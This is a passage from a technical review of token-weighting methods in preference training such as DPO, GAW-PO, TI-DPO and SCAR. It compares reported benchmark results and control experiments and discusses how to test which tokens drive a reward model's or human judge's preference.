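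Replacing the single average direction with several barely changed the mean benchmark score. Dutulescu and colleagues grouped the chosen gradients into two, four or eight clusters and compared rejected tokens with each cluster's average. With eight clusters, these averages determined the score for 46.8% of tokens, more than twice the share that the single average determined. The mean benchmark score was 47.9, compared with 47.8 without clusters.

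The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The multiplier shared by all tokens in a pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27 by the time the gap between the two responses' summed log-ratios reaches $1/\beta$. That gap is 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 500 at $\beta = 0.002$, so with a small $\beta$ training keeps pushing the responses apart long after the model ranks them correctly. This lowers the probability of correct text in the rejected response as well as that of the mistakes.

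Dutulescu and colleagues trained models with standard DPO and GAW-PO at seven values of $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.002 and averaged the results over eleven benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. DPO did best at about 0.02 and deteriorated sharply at lower values, losing almost all of its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO stayed stable throughout and reached its best average, 47.8, at 0.002, compared with 42.0 at 0.1. That best average was also higher than DPO's. The learning rate in these runs was five times DPO's in the main comparison, which may have made DPO's collapse worse.

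The stability is consistent with the idea that GAW-PO protects useful text, but its weights also halve the total penalty on rejected responses. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 produced an average of 45.7 at $\beta = 0.002$, so most of the protection against collapse comes from the smaller penalty and does not require identifying which tokens to penalize less.

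## Do the weights improve training, and does that show they are right?

A weighting method can improve training for reasons unrelated to which tokens it picks, as GAW-PO's smaller penalty showed. Three studies compare several token-weighting methods on shared data. In each, the researchers' own method came first, but the ranking of the other methods differs between studies.

### Three comparisons

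Yang and colleagues trained two Llama models and one Mistral model, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and averaged their results. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and HumanEval contains programming problems. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that gives every token in an answer the same credit.

| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | cDPO | TIS-DPO | GRPO | TI-DPO |
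|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.0 | 65.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 70.7 | 70.0 |
| GSM8K | 68.0 | 69.3 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 75.7 | 73.0 |
| GPQA | 22.7 | 24.0 | 25.1 | 24.5 | 28.0 | 26.0 |
| HumanEval | 59.3 | 61.0 | 61.9 | 65.5 | 64.3 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 55.5 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 62.5 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| IFEval | 70.5 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 75.7 |
| **Average** | 56.7 | 57.7 | 58.5 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 62.3 |

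The table reports averages without any measure of spread. If we treat each benchmark question as an independent success or failure, the difference between two averages has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, not counting variation between training runs. TI-DPO's lead of 4.6 points over DPO is far larger than that, and it leads on all six benchmarks. Its lead of 1.2 points over TIS-DPO is less than two standard errors, and its lead of 0.2 over GRPO is negligible. GRPO came second without token weights, but it learns from the model's own answers instead of a fixed set of pairs.

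Dutulescu and colleagues retrained TIS-DPO, TI-DPO and AAO alongside GAW-PO. All models started from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and trained for one epoch on about 209,000 preference pairs. Each score is an average over eleven benchmarks and three runs with different random seeds. The paper gives a standard deviation for each benchmark but not for the averages, so the margins below are one standard error, calculated by combining the published values as if they were independent.

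| Method | Learning rate | Average | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 39.86 | −1.16 ± 0.20 |
| AAO | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 40.52 | −0.50 ± 0.18 |
| TI-DPO | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 40.91 | −0.11 ± 0.22 |
| DPO | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 41.02 | – |
| TIS-DPO | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 41.34 | +0.32 ± 0.22 |
| GAW-PO | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 41.99 | +0.97 ± 0.18 |

By this estimate, GAW-PO's lead over DPO and its 0.65 lead over TIS-DPO both exceed the noise. TIS-DPO and TI-DPO are indistinguishable from DPO. The margins of error may be too narrow, however. The untrained model's scores vary about as much between runs as the trained models' do, so much of the spread comes from generating the answers again. The paper doesn't say whether each seed also meant a new training run.

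GAW-PO's lead over DPO is also uneven. Two benchmarks, BBH (reasoning) and LiveCodeBench (programming), account for almost three quarters of it. On GPQA, GAW-PO scored 3.5 points below DPO and 1.7 points below the untrained model.

The learning rates are a bigger problem for this comparison, because GAW-PO's was five times DPO's. When both methods used the higher rate, in the tests of different values of $\beta$, they behaved similarly at the larger values. The main comparison used one of those larger values, 0.1, so the learning rate may account for much of the 0.97-point difference.

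Dutulescu and colleagues also changed the rival methods from their published forms. They rescaled TIS-DPO's weights within each response, trained TI-DPO without its second loss term, and replaced AAO's learned thresholds with fixed ones. These changes are reasonable for comparing token weights, but they may not show each method at its best.

Huang and colleagues used two Llama-3-8B models, the Instruct version and one with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs for each. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. They evaluated every model three times, and the table shows the means with 95% confidence intervals. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates. TDPO adds a drift correction to DPO but weights all tokens equally.

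| Method | SFT, AlpacaEval | SFT, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.6 ± 1.9 | 9.7 ± 0.6 | 33.9 ± 1.1 | 36.9 ± 0.8 |
| TI-DPO | 8.3 ± 1.7 | 9.8 ± 0.4 | 35.0 ± 0.5 | 37.5 ± 1.2 |
| TDPO | 10.7 ± 1.4 | 13.2 ± 1.1 | 37.0 ± 1.0 | 39.4 ± 1.6 |
| DPO | 21.9 ± 1.6 | 38.3 ± 0.4 | 49.0 ± 0.0 | 55.3 ± 1.6 |
| OTPO | 22.4 ± 1.8 | 45.6 ± 0.9 | 52.3 ± 1.1 | 52.5 ± 0.1 |
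| SimPO | 29.8 ± 2.5 | 46.0 ± 1.3 | 57.0 ± 0.5 | 55.9 ± 1.1 |
| AttentionPO | 21.7 ± 0.4 | 50.8 ± 1.9 | 60.2 ± 0.6 | 52.3 ± 0.7 |

AttentionPO beats DPO by 12.5 points in one column and 11.2 in another, ties in a third and loses by 3 points in the fourth. SimPO, which weights the tokens within a response equally, beats AttentionPO in two of the four columns. All three evaluations used the same trained models, so the intervals reflect only the sampling of answers and the judge's variability.

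TI-DPO, which performed best in Yang and colleagues' study, made little difference in Huang and colleagues' study. In the single evaluation that Huang and colleagues report as their main result, the SFT model's length-controlled win rate was 9.20% before preference training, 9.94% after TI-DPO and 22.88% after DPO. They tried to make TI-DPO work by testing two values of $\beta$, three learning rates and several settings for numerical precision. For DPO and most other baselines, they downloaded models that another team had already tuned.

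### The total weight matters too

A set of weights determines how much each token counts relative to the others and how much the whole response counts. The effect on how much the whole response counts can be large when the weights sum to 1.

Suppose both responses have 300 tokens, and training has moved every chosen token's log-ratio to 0.05 and every rejected token's to −0.05. With uniform weights of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the gap between the implicit rewards is 3. The multiplier shared by all tokens in the pair (leaving out the constant $\beta$) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, so the pair now has little effect on DPO training. If the weights in each response sum to 1 instead, the gap is only 0.01 and the multiplier is still 0.4975. Getting the same gap as DPO would take a $\beta$ of 30 for these responses but 10 for responses of 100 tokens, so no single $\beta$ matches DPO at both lengths.

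The gradient on each token is also 300 times smaller on average. With plain gradient descent, the model would barely learn. Most language-model training uses optimizers such as AdamW, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradients and so cancel most of this constant factor. With these optimizers, the main effect is that training keeps widening the margin between the two responses long after the model ranks them correctly, as in DPO with a very small $\beta$. Comparing methods at the same $\beta$ can therefore favour or penalize one solely because of its total weight.

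Huang and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each token's share by the length of the response. They also tested a version without that factor and raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate. This 400-fold increase is close to the average response length of about 360 tokens. The shares within each response stayed the same and the average total barely changed, so the main difference was that long and short responses now had equal totals. The Instruct model's Arena-Hard win rate fell from 52.1 to 44.6, while its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 60.8 to 62.0. The 7.5-point drop on Arena-Hard is larger than many of the gains that papers attribute to better token weights, even though no token's share of its response had changed.

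TI-DPO's total weight is hard to determine because it is unclear whether Yang and colleagues scale the bell curve to sum to 1. The average weights they report for each benchmark don't match either a scaled or an unscaled curve.

| Version of TI-DPO's weights | Average weight in a 300-token response | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts sum to 1 | 0.003 | 1 |
| Gradient scores sum to 1, bell curve as printed | 0.18 | 54 |
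| Reported average for GSM8K | 0.34 | 102 |
| Reported average for TruthfulQA | 0.78 | 234 |
| Dutulescu and colleagues' version | 1 | 300 |

Dividing every score in a response by the largest one would explain why the top words in the headache example have weights of exactly 1.00. But ten of the thirteen words in that example's rejected answer have weights of 0.21 or less, while three quarters of the weights on TruthfulQA are reportedly 0.70 or higher. The TruthfulQA weights would then be close to uniform, so they could hardly improve training by singling out a few words.

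A very small total weight might explain why TI-DPO did so little in Huang and colleagues' test. The lengths of its answers on Arena-Hard suggest that training barely changed the SFT model. They averaged 1,238 tokens, compared with 1,254 before training and 921 after DPO. However, AdamW would offset much of the reduction in gradient size. TDPO, which has no token weights, also stayed close to the untrained model, so the cause may be something the two set-ups shared. TI-DPO matched DPO when Dutulescu and colleagues made its weights average 1. The poor result in Huang and colleagues' table is therefore weak evidence against the gradient scores.

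### Equal weights and random weights

If a method's gain comes from its choice of tokens, replacing its weights with equal or random ones should remove the gain. The largest such effect is in TIS-DPO. Liu and colleagues found that its rate of safe answers fell from 96.7% to 74.9% with equal weights, about the same as DPO's 74.4%. With equal weights the method is nearly identical to TDPO, which scored 75.9%, so small details or chance can produce differences of about a point, but not a drop of 22 points.

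Total weight is an unlikely explanation here, because halving or doubling every weight through the constant $k$ barely changed the safety rate.

The balance between the two responses is harder to rule out as an explanation. If the log-ratios in the formula were random and spread evenly between the limits of −0.5 and 1.5, the average weight would be 1.94 for chosen tokens and 0.71 for rejected ones. The chosen response would then count 2.7 times as much as the rejected one, even though the weights contained no information about the tokens. We don't know the balance for the actual weights, but the equal-weight control sets it to 1, so comparing against that control can't separate the effect of the balance from the effect of weighting individual tokens.

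A related observation has the same weakness. In summarization training, Liu and colleagues saw the implicit reward of chosen responses fall under DPO but rise under TIS-DPO. But they multiplied each token's log-ratio by its weight before summing. If the heavily weighted tokens became more likely and the rest less likely, the weighted sum could rise while the whole response became less probable.

With random weights, TIS-DPO's safety rate dropped to 21%, but some of those weights may have been negative and reversed the training signal, as noted earlier. The size of the drop supports this reading. Positive random weights still push every token in the right direction, if by varying amounts, and in GAW-PO's tests they scored only 1.3 points lower than uniform weights. Reversed updates or some other fault probably caused the drop to 21%, rather than the choice of the wrong tokens.

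Yang and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on six categories of tasks. Averaged over the categories, the scores were:

| Version | Average of six categories |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 54.0 |
| Random weights | 55.2 |
| Uniform weights | 56.6 |
| No second loss term | 58.3 |
| No bell curve | 58.5 |
| Full TI-DPO | 60.7 |

In every category, the full method beat uniform weights, which beat random ones. Much of the benefit comes from the bell curve, which does not depend on the words. The gradient scores alone are 1.9 points better than uniform weights, and adding the bell curve gains another 2.2 points.

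Yang and colleagues do not give the size of the uniform and random weights with these results. If uniform meant a weight of 1 for every token, the total weight changed along with the choice of tokens. The scores are also hard to relate to the main comparison, because the model scores 33.0 for code here, while Yang and colleagues report 68.0 on HumanEval for a TI-DPO model of the same size.

Dutulescu and colleagues ran the most careful controls, using $\beta = 0.002$. In one, they gave every rejected token the average of GAW-PO's weights, 0.489. In the other, they drew each weight at random between 0 and 1. The table groups their eleven benchmarks by subject and includes a variant of GAW-PO that compares tokens with two average directions instead of one.

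| Weights on rejected tokens | Mathematics | Reasoning | Coding | Question answering | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 30.8 | 66.6 | 54.8 | 52.5 | 47.8 |
| GAW-PO, two directions | 31.5 | 66.8 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 46.6 |
| Uniform, 0.489 | 31.0 | 65.0 | 48.8 | 51.4 | 45.7 |
| Random, 0 to 1 | 31.0 | 64.1 | 44.7 | 51.3 | 44.5 |

In mathematics, it made no difference which tokens had the higher weights. This is surprising because the standard argument for token weights is that a wrong solution can contain many correct steps. The models improved a great deal in mathematics at this $\beta$. GAW-PO scored 16.8% on the 2024 AIME contest, compared with 7.4% in the main comparison, but uniform and random weights scored 17.1% and 16.7%.

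Coding accounts for almost four fifths of GAW-PO's lead over uniform weights. More than half of the lead comes from a single benchmark, HumanEval+, where GAW-PO scored 75.4 and uniform weights scored 62.4. The variant with two directions scored only 63.0 there, while the variants with four and eight directions scored about 75.6. It is hard to see why two directions would identify harmful tokens so much worse than one, four or eight, so a more likely explanation is that training with such a small $\beta$ sometimes damages the model's coding, for instance by changing how it formats its answers. Repeated training runs would show how often this happens.

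The leads on two other benchmarks look more reliable. All four gradient-based versions beat uniform weights by at least 2.2 points on BBH and 1.7 on MMLU, several times the reported standard deviations, so the choice of tokens probably helped there.

The random control is also flawed because its weights vary much more than GAW-PO's. They range from 0 to 1, while GAW-PO's all lie between 0.27 and 0.73. This difference alone could make training noisier. The uniform control has the opposite flaw, since its weights do not vary at all.

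### Shuffling the weights

A better control would shuffle a method's own weights among the tokens of each response. This would change only which token gets which weight, while the total, the spread, the largest weight and the balance between chosen and rejected responses would stay the same. None of the three studies reports this test.

The earlier TIS-DPO example for the rejected eggs response had weights of 1.65 for the first 14, 1.38 for the second and 1 for each of the other eight tokens. The total is 11.03. A shuffle might give 1.65 to the comma and 1.38 to "so", and the largest weight would land on one of the two 14s only a fifth of the time. Three comparisons would then separate the effects:

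| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| Weights of 1 → weights of 1.103 | Total weight |
| Weights of 1.103 → shuffled weights | Unevenness |
| Shuffled weights → original weights | Which tokens have the high weights |

Each version would need several training runs and its own search for the best $\beta$ and learning rate. Otherwise the comparison could again favour the method the researchers had tuned most.

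AttentionPO would be a good candidate for a shuffle test, because its weights are very uneven. In the SFT model, the most heavily weighted token in a chosen response holds 12% of the total weight on average. Huang and colleagues came close to a shuffle when they trained the Instruct model with the SFT model's attention. Its length-controlled win rate fell from 60.8 to 48.5, about the same as DPO's 49.0. Both sets of weights had the same total for each response, so the gain on this benchmark seems to depend on which tokens receive the weight.

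A method that favours surprising tokens may beat its shuffled version just because such tokens are useful to train on, as the random control for ConfPO suggested. A stricter test would swap weights only between tokens with similar probabilities and positions. If the method still did better than the shuffled version, that would show that its scores contain useful information beyond confidence and position.

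### What a training gain shows

A gain over DPO is very weak evidence that a method's token weights are right, because random weights, which contain no information about the tokens, can produce a larger gain than the method being tested. At $\beta = 0.002$, random weights scored 44.5, compared with 41.0 for DPO and 42.0 for GAW-PO in the main comparison. The better score came from the training settings and the smaller penalty on rejected responses. DPO also improved at a better-chosen $\beta$, so 41.0 is not its best possible result.

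A gain over shuffled weights would be more informative, because it would show, for that model, dataset and settings, that the method puts weight where it helps training. This is useful to a developer, but it would not by itself show that the weights are right.

Some evidence suggests that training value and correct attribution sometimes go together. The three versions of TIS-DPO ranked in the same order on safety as on agreement with GPT-4 about which words made a response harmless. The SFT model also did better on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard when the weights came from the stronger Instruct model's attention. But in both cases the better weights came from a model that had learned more, which could improve training and attribution separately.

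In the eggs example, weights could improve training without being right. One method might give a high weight only to the first 14, and another to both 14s. The trained models may be equally good, because the model copies its product into the final count. But if the judge reads only the final count, the first method has missed the token that decided the verdict, and the mistake would not show up in any benchmark score.

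## How can one check which tokens drove a judgement?

Changing the final count and asking the judge again would reveal the mistake. In the basic form of this direct test, a tester scores a response, deletes or replaces one token, scores the edited text with the same judge, and takes the difference. For a preference pair, the tester compares the margin between the two responses' scores before and after the edit. People, and language models that only name a winner, give no scores, so the tester has to repeat the comparison and count how often the verdict changes.

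Some language-model judges write out reasons before giving a verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that the verdict token only repeats a verdict already determined by those reasons, so its probability alone is a poor measure of an edit's effect. The judge must write new reasons for each edited response, which makes the test slower and noisier.

### What should take the token's place?

The result of this test can depend on what replaces the token. If a judge reads only the count, replacing the second 14 in the rejected eggs response with 12 raises the score. Replacing it with a blank leaves no count, and if the judge scores a missing count as low as a wrong one, the score stays the same. The 14 then appears not to matter, even though it made the response lose the comparison.

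Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, built a training method called P2T on the blank version of the test. They start from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and define a token's influence as

$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}),$$

where $R(E)$ is the original score and the second term is the score after an uninformative "null" token takes the place of token $i$. A 300-token response needs 300 extra scorings, so a dataset of 60,000 pairs of such responses would need 36 million.

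P2T needs only one forward and one backward pass to estimate the influence of every token. For each token, it multiplies the gradient of the judge's score with respect to the token's embedding by the difference between that embedding and the null token's. Unlike TI-DPO, it uses the gradient of a judge's score and estimates the effect of a specific replacement, the null token. The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly between the two embeddings, which may be far apart.

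Wu and colleagues compared four null tokens by training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with each and averaging its accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Null token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8 |
| Average of all embeddings in the vocabulary | 52.5 |
| All zeros | 51.4 |
| Marker for the end of a turn | 50.3 |
| No token scores (each token gets its step's reward) | 50.6 |

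They suggest that the end-of-turn marker did worst because it signals to the reward model that the answer is complete, and so adds information instead of removing it. These are training results, so they do not show which null token gives the most accurate measure of influence. But the choice of null token made a difference of 3.5 points, slightly more than the whole gain from scoring tokens.

The same experiments show that the token scores that work better for training can be worse as explanations. An explanation must show whether a token raised or lowered the score, which is the sign of its influence. P2T ignores the sign, so words that lower the score of a good step get extra reward, just like words that raise it. When Wu and colleagues kept the sign, accuracy fell from 53.8 to 52.6.

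Edits also produce text unlike the responses a judge normally sees, and a judge may react to the damage. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) changed only spelling and punctuation, then had four language-model judges decide which of two options each response supported. It argues that such noise can create the appearance of bias.

### When one word's effect depends on another

Suppose someone asks about a poisonous mushroom, and the response contains the words "not safe". A judge scores the response with both words, with only one of them, and with neither, while the rest of the text stays the same.

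| Words present | Judge's score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" alone | 0 |
| "safe" alone | −1 |
| "not safe" | +1 |

Removing "not" from the full response lowers the score from 1 to −1, so its deletion score is 2. Removing "safe" lowers the score from 1 to 0, so its deletion score is 1. The deletion scores add up to 3, although the two words together raise the judge's score by only 1.

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide the total exactly among the words. The calculation adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each word's contribution across those orders.

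| Order | "not" adds | "safe" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0 | +1 |
| "safe" first | +2 | −1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | 0 |

The answers differ because the words have a joint effect. "Not" adds nothing by itself and "safe" lowers the score by 1, so without a joint effect the pair would score −1. It scores +1, so the joint effect is 2. Deletion counts the full joint effect toward each word, because removing either word eliminates it. Shapley values give each word half, so "not" gets 0 + 1 = 1 and "safe" gets −1 + 1 = 0.

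A Shapley value of 0 for "safe" could easily mislead a reader. The word matters a great deal to this judge, but it lowers the score when it appears alone and raises it after "not", and the two effects cancel out. A cruder judge, who gives 1 point for the word "not" and ignores "safe", would produce the same Shapley values of 1 and 0. These values therefore cannot distinguish a judge who understands the warning from one who looks for a single word.

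No other pair of weights would match every score either. To match the scores for single words, "not" must have a weight of 0 and "safe" a weight of −1, but these add up to −1 instead of the +1 in the table. Matching the whole table requires a third number, +2, that is added only when both words are present. A 300-token response has 44,850 pairs of tokens, not counting groups of three or more.

By contrast, deletion gives too little credit to words that repeat each other's meaning. Suppose a response contains both "poisonous" and "do not eat it", and either warning is enough for it to win. Deleting only one doesn't change the judgement, so both get a deletion score of 0, as if the response would have won without any warning. Shapley values split the credit equally, giving each warning 0.5.

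Such dependence does less harm in training than in explanation, because a token's log-ratio depends on the text before it. A model can therefore learn to write "safe" after "not" without learning to write it elsewhere.

### SCAR: Shapley values from a reward model

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, used Shapley values to divide a reward model's score among the parts of a response. With $N$ parts, and $v(S)$ for the score when only the parts in $S$ are present, the value of part $i$ is

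$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$. SCAR replaces missing parts with blank spaces.

The exact calculation requires scoring every possible subset, which means 1,024 scorings for the ten-token eggs response and about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for a response of 300 tokens. SCAR reduces this number by grouping the text into a hierarchy. To evaluate a part, it adds or removes the other members of that part's group individually, but adds or removes each of the other groups as a whole. The result is an approximation called the Owen value, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parts. For longer responses, the parts can be phrases or sentences instead of tokens.

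Scoring whole phrases also helps when words depend on each other. If "not safe" is treated as one part, it gets the full joint effect, which does not have to be split between the two words. However, a phrase's score does not show which word inside it mattered.

In one example, the model completes a film review that begins "While some scenes were", and a sentiment classifier supplies the reward. SCAR gives "moving" +4.0 and "powerful" +2.2, while "disturbing" gets −0.5 and "sit", from "to sit through", gets −1.8. An earlier method, which splits the reward among tokens according to the reward model's attention, assigns much of it to the final full stop. SCAR's scores look more sensible, though many readers would expect "disturbing" to score lower than "sit".

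Cao and colleagues then used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning and compared the trained models' average rewards on held-out prompts.

| Task | Whole reward at the end | Reward split evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

A language-model judge preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training in 61.2% of comparisons, and its answers to instructions in 56.3%. These results measure SCAR's value for training. Cao and colleagues also prove that dividing the reward as SCAR does leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is true of any division with the same total, including an even one.

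Whether the scores explain the reward model's judgement depends on how the model handles fragments of a response. When the calculation adds a part, half of the other parts are missing on average, and a model trained on complete responses may score incomplete text erratically. Cao and colleagues list this among the method's limits.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten reward models to score single-token answers, the extreme case. For a prompt about the "greatest thing ever", words with positive sentiment scored higher. Positive words suit that prompt, but if tone also dominates the scores of fragments for other prompts, Shapley values will overstate the importance of emotional words.

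### Testing a set of tokens together

Many methods select a set of tokens, and a tester can remove or keep the whole set at once. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, introduced two measures for this. They were designed for classifiers, but they carry over to preference pairs if the margin takes the place of the classifier's confidence. Let $m$ be the margin by which the judge prefers the chosen response, and let $S$ be the selected tokens in both responses:

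$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(\text{all}) - m(\text{all except } S), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(\text{all}) - m(S \text{ only}).$$

If the chosen tokens drove the judgement, removing them should shrink or reverse the preference, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only those tokens should preserve the preference, so sufficiency should be low despite its name, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains.

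The mushroom example shows why both measures are necessary. "Not" ranks first by deletion and by Shapley value, and removing it reverses the score, which gives a comprehensiveness of 2. But "not" alone scores 0, so the whole effect is lost and its sufficiency is 1. Keeping "not safe" preserves the whole effect, so its sufficiency is 0. Testing sets of words can therefore reveal a dependence that a ranking of single words does not show.

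The tokens ConfPO selects in the rejected eggs response ("3", the first "14", the comma and "so") fail the comprehensiveness test. Removing them leaves "× 4 = 14 eggs.", so a judge who reads only the final count still sees the wrong number and objects. The selected tokens pass the sufficiency test, but misleadingly, because on their own they read "3 14, so" and the judge may mistake the first "14" for the final count now that it is the last number.

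A real test would also need to remove random sets of tokens of the same size for comparison. Removing 40% of the words damages almost any response, so a large fall in the score is weak evidence that the chosen tokens drove the judgement unless random deletions cause a smaller fall.

### Editing a behaviour instead of a token

Rewriting a response so that it still reads naturally avoids some of the damage caused by deleting tokens. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) changes one response in a pair along a chosen attribute and compares the new version with the other response. The rewrite is a counterfactual if the reward model's preference flips and a semifactual if it does not. Semifactuals are also useful because they show which changes are not enough to flip the preference.

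In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of why one response scored higher than another. Each explanation named a behaviour that was stronger in the higher-scoring response, such as giving a concrete example. They added the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. They then trained a language model to write explanations that pass both tests. The table shows how often explanations passed both for three reward models.

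| Source of the explanations | FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| RewardExplainer (Qwen3-4B) | 48.4% | 41.4% | 42.9% |

GPT-4o's explanations failed at least one test more than 60% of the time. The agreement between TIS-DPO's weights and the words GPT-4 named as making a response harmless is therefore weaker evidence for those weights, since a language model's account of what matters can differ from what moves a score. Some failures may come from poor rewrites, however, and GPT-4o had no training on the test. Passing shows only that the behaviour moves the score in the expected direction, and the effect may be much smaller than the gap between the two responses.

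Rewriting a text to test one feature can mislead, because the language model that rewrites it often corrects other features too. *RATE* (2024) demonstrates this with a feature that should not matter, whether a text starts with a vowel. One original starts with a vowel, contains typing errors and scores −7.6. Its rewrite starts with a consonant and scores −5.6, which suggests a vowel penalty of 2 points, but the rewrite also corrected the errors. When this rewrite is rewritten to start with a vowel again, it still scores −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites shows no effect.

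The correction also matters for real features. *RATE* finds that reward models' supposed preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of simpler tests. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so the correction is affordable for a feature of whole responses, but repeating it for every token would be too expensive.

### Asking people what decided them

The obvious way to check a human judgement is to ask the judge which words drove it. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argued for marking errors where they occur, because people find it hard to compare long answers with different mixtures of faults.

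In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to mark the spans they liked and disliked in a response and say why. A model then rewrote the disliked spans one by one from left to right, and each version formed a preference pair with the next. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary comparisons or complete rewrites. Neighbouring versions differ by one local edit, so asking the annotator to compare them would also test whether the marked span had affected their judgement.

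That second step is important because people are often wrong about their own reasons. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses. In 200 trials, the page asking them to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had chosen it. They didn't notice the swap in 91% of these trials. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response as "specific and accurate" and cited a detail that appeared only in that response.

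The original choices were not necessarily arbitrary. Some justifications still matched the response the person had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. People may also identify their reasons more accurately when they mark spans with both responses in view. But a fluent reason doesn't prove that it produced the choice. The spans in older datasets can be even further from a person's own reasons. According to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), annotators for one of *ERASER*'s datasets highlighted words to justify an answer they had been given.

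One can edit the text and ask people to judge it again, without asking for their reasons. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) showed participants variants of scientific abstracts with more or fewer of the words that preference training probably encourages. Participants preferred the variants with more such words in 52.4% of 4,038 judgements. The preference disappeared when one of the words was "nuanced", with participants choosing the variant with more of the words 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% for the other items. Detecting an effect this small takes thousands of judgements, so it isn't feasible to test every token of a long response this way.

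Model judges are cheaper than human judges, but they may respond to different things. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared people and language models on the same responses. People preferred fewer but more varied citations, while the models' preferences depended on the model and the data. On the SciArena dataset, every model judge had an identifiable length bias, but people had no reliable preference about length. A deletion test on a model judge could therefore correctly identify the words that drove its judgement, even if those words didn't matter to people.

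### Do probability scores pass these tests?

No published study appears to have compared surprisal, entropy or contrastive log-ratios with the spans people marked as reasons for a preference, or with a preference judge's scores after token edits. The closest evidence comes from translation and mathematics.

In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) checked whether a translation model's uncertainty can identify the words that people marked or corrected as errors. They measured average precision, which is higher when a ranking of tokens puts the errors near the top. A random ranking gets a score equal to the share of tokens that are errors.

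| Score | DivEMT (corrections) | WMT24 (marked errors) | QE4PE (corrections by six editors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Attention entropy, averaged over heads | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Surprisal | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| XCOMET-XXL, a trained error detector, with graded scores | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Another human editor, on average | – | – | 0.28 |

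Surprisal and entropy beat random ranking on all three datasets, so they contain information about errors, but they are far from reliable. XCOMET-XXL, a detector trained on human labels, does much better when it gives each token a graded probability of error. In its standard form, which only marks tokens as right or wrong, it scores 0.43, 0.09 and 0.22, slightly below entropy. The editors agreed poorly with each other. One editor's corrections predicted the others' with an average precision of only 0.28, partly because a correction is all or nothing while the other scores are graded. Disagreement between editors limits how well any score can match a single person's marks. Sarti and colleagues found that correlations rose when they combined several editors' labels.

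In translation, a model that is uncertain is often wrong, because the source text determines most of what is correct. Uncertainty may be less informative about preferences, which can depend on tone, length or a missing warning.

In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared entropy with a direct test on 500 mathematical solutions. They took a correct solution, replaced one token with the model's second most probable choice, and let the model write the rest. If the final answer became wrong, they counted the token as causal. They then ranked the tokens by entropy and by two scores of their own. One score replaces a token with padding and measures how much the model's probabilities for the final answer change. The other estimates a similar effect from a gradient. At every cutoff, ranking by either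 score identified more of the causal tokens than ranking by entropy.

The design of the test may account for part of this gap. Where the model is uncertain, its second choice is often a synonym, such as "thus" for "so", which leaves the answer unchanged. But where the model is confident, its second choice may be an error with a probability of 0.01, such as 14 for 12. The test therefore finds causal tokens at positions where the model would rarely have made a mistake on its own.

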